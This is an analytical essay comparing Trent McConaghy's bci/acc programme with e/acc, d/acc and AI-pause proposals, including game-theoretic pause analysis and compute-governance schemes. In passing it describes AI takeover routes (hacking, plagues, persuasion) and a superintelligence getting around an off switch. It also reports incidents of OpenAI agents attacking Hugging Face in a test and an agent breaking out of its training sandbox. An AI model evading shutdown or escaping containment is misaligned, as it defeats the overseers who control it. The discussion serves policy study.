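# Trent McConaghy's bci/acc compared with e/acc, d/acc and an AI pause

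## What bci/acc proposes and which alternatives McConaghy rejects

bci/acc is a proposal about how humans should respond to artificial intelligence that far outdoes them. Its author, the AI engineer Trent McConaghy, thinks such AI will arrive whatever anyone does. He wants people to speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces and put them in the hands of millions or billions of users, so that humans have enough computing power of their own to keep a role beside it. He set out the case in an essay, "bci/acc: A Pragmatic Path to Compete with Artificial Superintelligence", and talked it through in February 2024 with the podcast host Jim Rutt, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*. The name joins the abbreviation for brain-computer interface to "acc", short for accelerationism, the view that people should speed technology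 up rather than hold it back. McConaghy modelled it on "e/acc", effective accelerationism, a movement of technology optimists who favour faster progress in AI and much else, and he counts his own programme as a part of that movement.

McConaghy came to the subject through chip design and blockchains. He began doing AI research at Canada's defence department in 1997, according to CoinDesk's *Trent McConaghy*, a speaker biography from 2025. He then co-founded two companies that made AI tools for chip designers: Analog Design Automation in 1999, which Synopsys bought, and Solido Design Automation in 2004, which Siemens bought. In 2017 he launched Ocean Protocol, which uses blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) to run markets in data for AI. Ocean helped found the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a union of crypto projects, in March 2024 and left it in October 2025,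 as The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports. He first wrote in public about brain-computer interfaces as an answer to AI risk in 2016, after holding back for years because the idea seemed wild. He was still arguing for a merger with AI in August 2025, in a podcast episode that AI Podcast Picks' *Decentralised compute and merging with AI* recommends.

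### What he means by superintelligence

In his slide deck *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy defines AI as something that "can do a task that only a human could previously do". Narrow AI can do one or a few such tasks, and his examples include antenna design, circuit synthesis, translation and even the compilers that turn program code into machine instructions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all such tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) can do them all "at a level far exceeding a human". In conversation he speaks more loosely of systems 10, 100 or 1,000 times smarter than people in many domains.

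These definitions don't specify how well an AGI must do each task, or at what cost, which matters when someone predicts when AGI will arrive. Nobody has a scale for measuring whether one mind is 1,000 times smarter than another, either.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. McConaghy treats reading as established and writing as a later extension. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an MIT essay on AI and neural technology, considers both from the start.

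McConaghy's argument also relies on the term "substrate", meaning the physical material on which an intelligence runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks intelligence on silicon is as real as intelligence in a brain, and he sees no limit on it except the physical limits of the universe. Rutt largely agrees that humans set a low bar, since people hold perhaps four to six items in working memory and a neuron fires at most about once a millisecond. But he thinks brains still have an advantage because their roughly 100 trillion synapses can all work in parallel. He doubts that graphics chips, which run many copies of a narrow kind of calculation at once, are as flexible. McConaghy replies that the cortex also consists of one building block copied many times.

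### Why he expects it regardless

His main evidence is the demand for chips. By his account, in early 2024 Nvidia was selling every AI chip it could supply, and Meta was buying 350,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading model, along with 250,000 others. Google was building its own chips. The South Korean government and Samsung had committed $500 billion over twenty years to new chip factories, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was raising money for a rival to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that most of the industry depended on. McConaghy borrows from the writer Kevin Kelly the idea that technology has wants, and describes AI as pulling in the silicon it needs. His argument doesn't depend on that metaphor. Better AI raises the profit that companies expect from still better AI, so they buy more chips and chipmakers build more plants. Rivalry between the United States and China adds to this demand, and is his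 chief reason for thinking that nobody will slow down.

The chip orders show that companies expect AI to be profitable. It might be very profitable well short of ASI, so the orders are weaker evidence that AI will reach ASI than that it is moving toward it. In the closing slides of a longer *bci/acc* deck, McConaghy adds "And it will be sovereign" to "AI Superintelligence is coming", meaning that no person or government will own it or be able to switch it off. Chip demand is not evidence for this second claim, and a reader could reject it while accepting that ASI is coming. The idea comes from McConaghy's work on blockchains, where a program can keep running without anyone in charge of it.

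In February 2024 McConaghy put ASI three to ten years away, or between 2027 and 2034. He based the range on the people he talked to, his reading and the rush for silicon, not on a model. Rutt suspected that ASI was more than ten years away.

Most experts in a recent survey expect even AGI much later than McConaghy expects ASI. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is much stricter than McConaghy's. A system on the market must beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date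 was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. McConaghy's latest date for ASI is five years earlier than the median expert's 25% date for AGI, which is a lesser achievement.

Some forecasters' timelines are closer to McConaghy's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, one of three forecasters gives a 60% chance that an "Automated Coder" will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. It, too, falls short of ASI, and the forecast assumes that development goes as fast as the technology allows, which McConaghy takes for granted. The same group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it,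 and proposes holding it off until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The urgency of bci/acc depends on the claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2034, which does not follow from its being inevitable.

### Counting computers in people

McConaghy compares machines with humans using a unit he credits to the programmer George Hotz, in which "1 person" equals 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion arithmetic operations a second. An H100 chip reaches a little under one petaflop at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training. By this measure, one chip equals about a twentieth of a person, and Meta's 350,000 chips equal roughly 17,000 people.

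McConaghy does not apply the unit very consistently. At one point he compares one brain with silicon that has the processing power of ten million people, but he doesn't name the machines. Matching that power would take some 200 million H100s, nearly 600 times as many as Meta bought. He also says chips reached human level in about 2014. Even the later H100 reaches only a twentieth of that level, so his date can at best be true of whole supercomputers.

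The larger difficulty is that petaflops measure how much arithmetic a computer can do, not what that arithmetic achieves. The same chips can run a brilliant program or a useless one. McConaghy himself calls the Bitcoin network the largest computer in the world, and says that most of what it computes has no use beyond securing the currency. Even among AI systems the link between computing power and capability is loose, because training methods and data also affect what a model can do. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose model relies heavily on computing power, call the idea that a single figure for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". And if supercomputers did pass one "person" around 2014, none of them could then do all that a person does, so Meta's chips did not amount to 17,000 extra minds. The figure does support the narrower point that hardware may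 no longer be what holds AI back, so the machines a better program would need could already exist.

### The ants

McConaghy argues that an ASI 1,000 times smarter than humans would put humans in the position of ants. Humans, he says, are at least 1,000 times smarter than ants and do not respect ants' rights. If ants asked people to become as simple as ants, people would refuse.

McConaghy does not claim to know that ASI would treat humans badly. He tells Rutt that the chance of it respecting human rights might be 10% or 90%, and that all he needs is a reasonable chance that it will not. That is enough reason to take the danger seriously, since a one-in-ten chance of losing everything would justify a great deal of effort. But it is a much weaker reason to choose one response over another. Someone who believes the 90% figure might prefer to work on raising it to 99% rather than on brain-computer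 interfaces for healthy people.

The analogy also leaves out the most hopeful part of the human position, which is that people design AI systems, train them on human writing and test them before release, as ants never did with people. These efforts may fail, but they are a reason to think that the odds depend partly on how people build the systems, and that nobody can work out those odds from the gap in intelligence alone.

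### The options on his slides

McConaghy then runs through the responses that other people have suggested and gives nearly every one a single line of rebuttal.

| Option | What it would mean | McConaghy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Let go, this is evolution" | Accept AI as humanity's successor | "humanity wants a role in the future" |
| Cage it, or unplug it | Confine the system and keep an off switch | A superintelligent system would get around the switch or the people guarding it |
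| "Slow it down then solve it" | Buy time for safety research | "no actual brakes" |
| "Let everyone have at it, speed it up" | Spread many AIs widely so that they check one another | "doesn't mitigate AI overtaking" |
| "Get an AGI to solve it" | Hand the safety problem to a capable AI | A clown emoji |
| "Align the AI via a post-hoc wrapper" | Train first, add restrictions afterwards | "endless jailbreaks" |
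| "Align the AI while growing it" | Shape the system's goals as its abilities increase | "Start with 1x" |
| "We need a competitive substrate" | Give humans hardware to match | "This has promise..." |

McConaghy's answer to "let go" is about what people want, so evidence about AI could not overturn it. In most of his other replies, he predicts that something will fail, and he could be wrong.

The clown is the least developed of these objections. The joke is presumably that the plan is circular, because people would have to trust the AGI before it had solved the problem of how to trust AGIs. That worry is real, but the standard response is to use systems weak enough for humans to check and have them help with the next, slightly stronger ones. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 with roughly this aim. McConaghy may have an answer to this response, but the slide does not include one.

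The claim of "endless jailbreaks" is better supported. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, and jailbreaks have a long record of defeating restrictions added after training. But a jailbreak shows that a user can misuse a model, not that the model would act against humans without being asked, and the slide conflates the two.

McConaghy names no problem with "Align the AI while growing it", unlike the other alternatives. He asks whether anyone can align something 1,000 times smarter than humans, and answers that one should start at 1x, with a system at about the human level, and keep it aligned as it grows. This is closer to a suggestion than a rejection. It is also very nearly the method he proposes for bci/acc, in which the machine attached to a person starts out weak and gains power only as the connection improves. If growing a system slowly under human feedback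 can work there, it could also work for an AI with no brain attached, unless the direct link to the brain is decisive. He thinks it is, so his case against ordinary alignment research depends on the quality of that link.

The two alignment options may have been an afterthought. McConaghy's *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, a shorter and apparently earlier deck, lists six ideas but neither of these options.

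### The proposal

McConaghy wants to save something broader than the human species as it now exists. His stated goal, in the Foresight Institute's first-person profile *Trent McConaghy*, is "to help ensure that humanity has a role in an increasingly autonomous world". He tells Rutt that he would be content if, a century from now, some of the intelligences running on silicon or its successor could trace their history back to human minds. People who wish to stay biological may do so, but the plan does not depend on them.

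bci/acc is his way of getting there. Humans need a substrate that can compete with silicon, and he sees two ways to obtain one: upload the mind to a computer, or connect the brain to one. He sets uploading aside as an unsolved scientific problem, too distant to matter for ASI, whereas he regards BCIs as mainly an engineering problem that money and effort can hurry along. Each user would have a silicon co-processor, a computer joined to that one person's brain and meant to become part of the person, and the bandwidth of the link, the amount of information it carries per second, would limit how much of the machine's power the person could use. Companies could begin with implants for patients, as Neuralink has, or with headsets and glasses that need no surgery and that ordinary consumers would buy for such things as silent messaging. McConaghy expects buyers of the second kind to keep demanding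 more bandwidth until they accept implants or other invasive methods. A few enhanced individuals would not be enough for him; a good part of humanity has to take part, and before ASI arrives. He likens this to a horse race, and says that the human horse is losing.

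## Why McConaghy thinks AI cannot be paused

If people could hold AI at its present level for twenty years, there would be no hurry to connect anyone's brain to a computer. McConaghy's argument therefore depends on a pause being impossible or useless. He summarizes his case on a slide as "no actual brakes", but on The Jim Rutt Show he makes four claims: a pause fails if even one developer breaks it; the United States and China have too much at stake to stop; governments would use safety as a pretext for control while development continued under them; and a pause would leave the danger of superintelligence unsolved. McConaghy doesn't distinguish between these claims, but they need different evidence, since someone can think a pause very unlikely and still think it would help.

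### One defector

McConaghy argues that a pause works only if every group slows down, because a single group that carries on could come to dominate the rest. A simple game shows when this argument holds. Two powers each decide whether to pause or race, and each cell gives the payoff to the power choosing the row. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
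| Race | 4 | 2 |

A power that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both powers race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and within it McConaghy is right that neither power will pause.

But the table counts winning as a gain, while his own ant analogy implies that an ASI might disregard its builders along with everyone else. If the chance of that is p and the result scores zero, every outcome that involves racing is worth (1 − p) times as much.

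| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 − p |
| Race | 4(1 − p) | 2(1 − p) |

If one power pauses, the other now does better by racing only if 4(1 − p) is more than 3, which means p is below 0.25. Above that, neither power gains by breaking a mutual pause. If one power races, the other's payoff from racing is still twice its payoff from pausing, so a mutual race remains stable too. Which outcome the powers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

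We can also use the game to work out how much trust a pause would need. If q is the chance that the rival keeps its word, pausing is the better choice when q is greater than (1 − p)/3p. A government has to be about 78% sure of its rival at p = 0.3, 33% sure at p = 0.5 and 4% sure at p = 0.9, so more frightened governments need less verification.

McConaghy puts the chance that ASI respects human rights at 10% to 90%, so p could fall on either side of the threshold, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. At p = 0.1, racing against a pausing rival has a payoff of 3.6 and his claim holds, but at p = 0.9 the payoff is only 0.4 and racing would be irrational. His best defence is that governments act on their own estimates. A government that puts p at 5% will race even if the true figure is 50%, and the more groups can build ASI, the more likely it is that at least one is this confident.

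The game's scoring favours racing because it puts catastrophe only one point below losing the race to a rival. A worse score for catastrophe would lower the threshold. But the game also favours pausing, because it assumes that a mutual pause removes the danger completely, which McConaghy denies.

### The United States, China and the bomb

McConaghy sees the core of the AI race as the United States and its proxies against China and its proxies, with a lot of money already made and far more to come. The argument is older than his essay. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* gives a version from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which efforts to slow AI mostly slow the United States and leave the lead to people elsewhere. People still make the argument. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the columnist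 Leavy replied within days in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) that the plan helped Beijing, approvingly citing a burst of posts by President Trump about winning.

McConaghy compares AI with nuclear weapons, which still exist after decades of disarmament talks. That is a fair criticism of disarmament, but under a pause, developers would keep the systems they already have and not build the next ones. The closer precedent is non-proliferation, which has a much better record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the few it had built.

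Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and originated d/acc, a programme for speeding up defensive technology, is generally against slowing technology down. Yet in *d/acc* (2025) he lists "the success of nuclear non-proliferation so far" among the cases where holding back has worked to some extent. He adds that holding back can't work forever, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead.

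Arms treaties between hostile powers do break down. Alexander, who now supports a slowdown, reviews their record in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But McConaghy expects ASI by 2034, so a treaty that held for even fifteen years would be very valuable.

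AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that strengthens McConaghy's argument. Nuclear warheads earn no income, whereas companies sell AI to anyone who will pay, and they can copy a finished model like any other file. Governments asking for a pause would be asking some of their largest companies to give up income.

### Safety as a pretext

McConaghy expects governments to use safety to justify extending surveillance and taxation, and in early 2024 he saw this beginning in European and American talk of limits and import bans. In his view, development would continue, but inside groups that governments control or track.

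Buterin shares part of this worry. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and that any safety law would by default exempt a government's own forces and the companies that work closely with them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten feared that an American intelligence or military agency would secretly break any pause. If they are right, an ordinary ban would push the most dangerous work into secrecy.

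The United States has not used AI safety to take over the industry so far. In September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's appeal, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government could have used the appeal, which came from a leading AI company, as a pretext for a takeover, but it let the companies supervise themselves. Another administration might use such an appeal to take control.

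Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Limits designed by the leading companies could keep their rivals behind them. McConaghy's warning about power concerns governments and does not cover this possibility.

### What the extra time would buy

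McConaghy thinks the last of the four claims, that slowing AI down doesn't solve the problem, is probably the most serious. Rutt suggested in reply that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, would agree that nobody has a solution yet, but would ask for another ten years to get the mathematics of one to work. Rutt didn't think this was absurd, though he too expects no pause because the powers are in an arms race. McConaghy answered that people already have several interesting ideas, some with merit.

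That doesn't answer the point. An idea with merit still needs years of testing, and McConaghy's slides dismiss most of the ideas in a line each. His programme could also use the time a pause would provide. He compares the situation to a horse race, and holding back the AI horse is an obvious way to help the human one.

In the race game, whether a pause holds depends on how much it reduces the danger. If the danger that remains when development resumes has probability r, a mutual pause is worth 3(1 − r), and it holds only if that is more than 4(1 − p). If the pause achieves nothing, r equals p and racing is the better choice at every level of danger. If p is one half, the pause has to bring the danger below one third to hold. So if McConaghy is right that a pause solves nothing, he is also right that someone will break it, but if a pause does reduce the danger, it may hold.

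Amodei has changed his mind about the value of extra time. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and believes that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how far a year of research lowers p, and Amodei has a commercial interest in AI. But he asks for less time than Yudkowsky, who wants ten years, and he says what researchers would study.

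### A brake in the hardware

Buterin's January 2025 essay contains the best technical reply to the claim of "no actual brakes". He would first choose to regulate through legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware. They leave consumer devices alone.
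2. The trusted chip lets the hardware run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these has no military ties.
3. The signatures are the same for every device, so the bodies cannot approve one data centre and refuse another.
4. In normal times all three sign each week, and developers hardly notice.
5. If AI close to superintelligence starts to risk catastrophic damage, a single body can stop the machines by withholding its signature.

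The third step addresses much of McConaghy's case. A government can't quietly exempt its own army, because a signature that keeps the army's machines running keeps everyone else's running too. A country also can't agree to pause and then carry on with the locked hardware it already has. Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

The scheme would not cover hardware made before the agreement, which would have no lock, and every country that makes AI chips would have to take part. Any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI, which gives people a reason to threaten or bribe it. Buterin himself calls liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps", because AI that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

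Coinlive reported that an unnamed user called the proposal naive without military enforcement, which the user was sure would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it less difficult than other kinds of pause, because countries would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began, and a defector would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation. In the race game, this makes it much harder for one power to race in secret, but it leaves open who would stop a power that raced openly.

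Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer a harsher answer in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Rivals would have a motive to act because, as *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains, superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't building it, even if it poses no danger to humanity. But acting would mean attacking each other's data centres, which a government might well regard as war.

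Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through customer records and the huge power needs of data centres, and move them all to sites that each side can inspect. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country training a dangerous AI on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring technology is still one or two years from being ready. The forecasters think China might accept the plan because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

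Others would set a fixed limit on computing power. Keep the Future Human, an essay arguing against building AGI for now, gives an example with limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The second limit equals about 100,000 H100 chips, or 5,000 "people" in McConaghy's unit. Meta's order of 350,000 chips is more than three times that number. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed an international agreement with chip tracking, training thresholds and inspections. The blog Continuations argues that even a coarse agreement between the United States and China would cause a significant delay, because the next stage of the race needs so much new computing capacity.

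All of these schemes rely on AI needing large numbers of specialised chips from a few factories. McConaghy takes the same fact as evidence that ASI is coming.

### Brakes since 2023

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company stopped. Rutt cited this in 2024 as proof that such appeals achieve nothing, and McConaghy agreed.

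By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading companies were making appeals of their own. Amodei justified his by saying that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

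None of this is a pause, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. He wants legislation that limits the speed of AI development to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, a small example of the cooperation that McConaghy thought the race would prevent.

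In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next word, or piece of a word, is on average as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Companies would agree not to go below a given score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

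A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. McConaghy could use the second condition, since brain-computer interfaces that worked as he hopes would raise human abilities and, with them, the limit on AI. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

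After an agent broke out of its training sandbox, OpenAI temporarily halted both the training and the testing of its strongest models in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". So a company can pause for a while without waiting for its rivals. But in saying that pausing alone hurt it competitively, OpenAI is making the same argument McConaghy makes about defectors.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered the perplexity proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures, which laboratories rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he thinks perplexity makes a poor limit by itself. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. A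 company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models stronger by doing more reinforcement learning.

Amodei writes that some of the coordination that would do most to slow AI down is also legally difficult for the companies and will need government support. Congress could remove this obstacle by passing a law, without China's agreement.

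## How bci/acc differs from e/acc and d/acc

McConaghy counts bci/acc as a branch of e/acc, and Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, calls d/acc "a subspecies of e/acc". Both men like e/acc's enthusiasm for technology, but they think the movement has no good answer to what humans will do once machines are much smarter than they are.

### The founding notes of e/acc

Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord, both writing under pseudonyms, begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) with thermodynamics. They take up the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. They conclude that futures are more likely if matter in them captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Living things do this well because they copy themselves, and intelligence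 helps them find new resources faster than evolution alone would. Companies and states compete for resources in a similar way. Jezos and bayeslord therefore regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too, which moves resources to the organisations that use them best.

The two writers conclude from this that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe". A commenter replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The objection seems fair, because even if physics makes some outcome likely, people can still reasonably want a different one. England's idea is also a hypothesis about certain physical systems, and applying it to the spread of civilisation among the stars requires many further assumptions.

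Beff and bayeslord's case for markets doesn't depend on the physics. They argue that regulators see only part of a complicated economy, use simple models of it, and can spread one mistake to everyone they regulate, while competing firms try many things at once. To show why this variety matters, they cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which holds that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

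If half of an economy grows at 2% a year and the other half at 10%, average growth starts at 6% and then rises, at first by about 0.16 percentage points a year, because the faster half keeps gaining share. If every firm grew at 6%, average growth would stay at 6%.

The average rises only because the slower half becomes a smaller part of the whole. If human minds are the slow growers and machine minds the fast ones, then by the same arithmetic humans will end up as a negligible share of a thriving civilisation. The founders of e/acc can accept this. They say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and they think minds will have to move to other materials to spread through space.

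### What McConaghy takes from e/acc

On The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy praises e/acc for its optimism and for accepting that markets and rivalry rule out a slowdown. He also likes its proposal to prevent a single AI from dominating by letting everyone have their own. Thousands or even billions of superintelligent AIs, or people in control of them, could keep one another in check. He compares this to the three branches of the American government and, better still, to the thousands of computers that jointly run a blockchain. He thinks e/acc is open to brain-computer interfaces but hasn't emphasised them.

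He is more critical in his slides, where he objects that speeding up for everyone "doesn't mitigate AI overtaking". Both statements can be true. A balance among AIs might stop any one of them from taking over, but it wouldn't protect humans, who would be too weak to affect it.

Speeding everything up has a further problem, which McConaghy doesn't mention. Suppose ASI is ten years away and good enough BCIs are twenty years away. Doubling the speed of work on both would bring ASI in five years and BCIs in ten, which is still too late. His programme works only if BCIs gain on AI, so people must favour one technology over another. The founders of e/acc would leave that choice to the market. McConaghy relies on consumer demand too, but he also wants people to speed up BCIs deliberately.

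McConaghy attributes the view that his slides call "Let go, this is evolution" to Google co-founder Larry Page and others, not to e/acc. Having worked on evolutionary algorithms, he thinks it could well come true, though he would dislike that. But e/acc's founding notes are closer to Page's view than this distinction suggests. In them, Beff and bayeslord argue that human intelligence would never have emerged if every species had feared evolutionary forks from itself. They also call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism, the improvement of humans through technology, as the only moral path, and they expect people to look back on that view as they now do on geocentrism.

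McConaghy isn't attached to the human form either. His slides end with people moving to a "pure silicon stack", in a world of general intelligences that are "some of AI origin, some of human, some a mix". Unlike e/acc's founders, though, he wants some of those intelligences to come from humans. Suppose humans die out, leaving no uploaded or merged successors, and conscious machines that descend from no human mind go on to fill the galaxy. That would be a success by the standard of e/acc's founding notes, but McConaghy would consider it a loss. If some of those minds had once been human, he would be satisfied and e/acc's founders wouldn't object. They might even welcome BCIs, since they want people to work on technologies that move minds off biology.

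McConaghy's only argument for caring about ancestry is that he and many other people do. But e/acc supporters' wish for as much intelligence as possible is also a preference, and probably a less common one.

### Whether many AIs would keep one another in check

Buterin calls the idea of many balanced AIs "polytheistic AI". He explained his doubts about it in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. An AI that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, but its lead widens if growth is faster than exponential.

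A simple formula shows how quickly this can happen. If an AI's power x grows at a rate of x², an AI with twice the power improves four times as fast. Power might grow this way if a better AI did more research and got more out of each piece. An AI that starts at x₀ then has a power of x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t. The table compares a leader that starts at 1.1 with a follower that starts at 1, in arbitrary units.

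| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's power relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

Soon after this the formula gives the leader infinite power, so a shortage of chips, energy or ideas would eventually have to slow a real AI down, though its lead might already be decisive by then. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which whoever finds one breakthrough uses it to find the next ones before anyone else can react.

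The formula leaves out copying. Rivals can hire the leader's staff, steal its model or train their own systems on its outputs, all of which narrow the gap. So a balance is possible if ideas spread faster than the leader improves. McConaghy's trust in checks and balances depends on this, but nobody knows whether it will hold when AI does most of the research.

His blockchain example is also weaker than it looks. The Ethereum community did not want any single version of the network's software to run more than half of the network. The share of the leading version, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, credits deliberate, coordinated effort and not the market. He points out that once AIs are more powerful than humans, nobody will be able to push them back into balance. The computers on a blockchain also check one another by repeating the same calculations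 under the same rules, whereas rival superintelligences would have no shared rules unless someone managed to impose them.

Even a stable balance would leave humans as pets, Buterin adds. That is very close to the objection on McConaghy's slide.

The same argument about growth applies to people with silicon co-processors. If their abilities grow faster than exponentially, the first people with a high-bandwidth link could get far ahead of everyone else. McConaghy wants a large part of humanity to take part, which would reduce that risk. But he also predicts that if Western governments don't allow invasive BCIs, "hungry smaller nations will do it first", and with such fast growth, a head start of a few years could matter a great deal.

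### Attack and defence

McConaghy mentions d/acc only once in the interview, as another variation on e/acc focused on decentralization or defence. He doesn't say whether he disagrees with it, so readers have to infer the disagreements from what each man says about his own programme.

Buterin asks whether each technology makes attack or defence easier. Easier defence means fewer deaths, and he argues that it also makes freedom easier to keep. Switzerland could sustain referendums and strong local government partly because its mountains protected it. On the open Eurasian steppe, people had to conquer or be conquered, and they tended to end up under the strongest ruler. These examples are selective, since Albania is also mountainous and was a dictatorship under Enver Hoxha, but it makes sense that people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector.

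Defence also means people don't have to agree on who is dangerous. Buterin learned how hard it is to agree on this when he proposed that Gitcoin, a funding programme for Ethereum projects, let people pay to reduce a project's grant, and many people hated the idea. A government has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease if a vaccine arrives quickly, and less reason to hunt down every hacker if computers are secure.

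He sorts defensive technologies into four kinds:

- **Physical defence** consists mostly of infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as satellite internet and local supplies of food and power. Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.
- **Biological defence** includes air filters, ultraviolet lamps, tests of wastewater and vaccines that local facilities can make. Buterin imagines a virus that each carrier passes to 18 others. Clean indoor air might cut this to nine, and vaccines and other measures would then have to bring it below one for the outbreak to die out.
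- **Cyber defence** includes secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets people prove, say, that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.
- **Information defence** includes Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X), which favours notes that users on both sides of the political divide approve.

In his 2025 essay *d/acc*, Buterin connects these to AI by asking how an AI would take over the world. It might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Cyber, biological and information defences would make each of these harder.

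McConaghy's programme has no equivalent, apart from his proposals for protecting brain data. It may need one more than most programmes do, because if bci/acc succeeds, it will create a great many very capable people. Suppose a million people have the means to start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 63%. A balance of power among them doesn't help much, because it deters only people who fear retaliation and can't stop a virus once it is spreading. Buterin warns that decentralized acceleration without defence risks either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power.

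### Buterin's road to a merge

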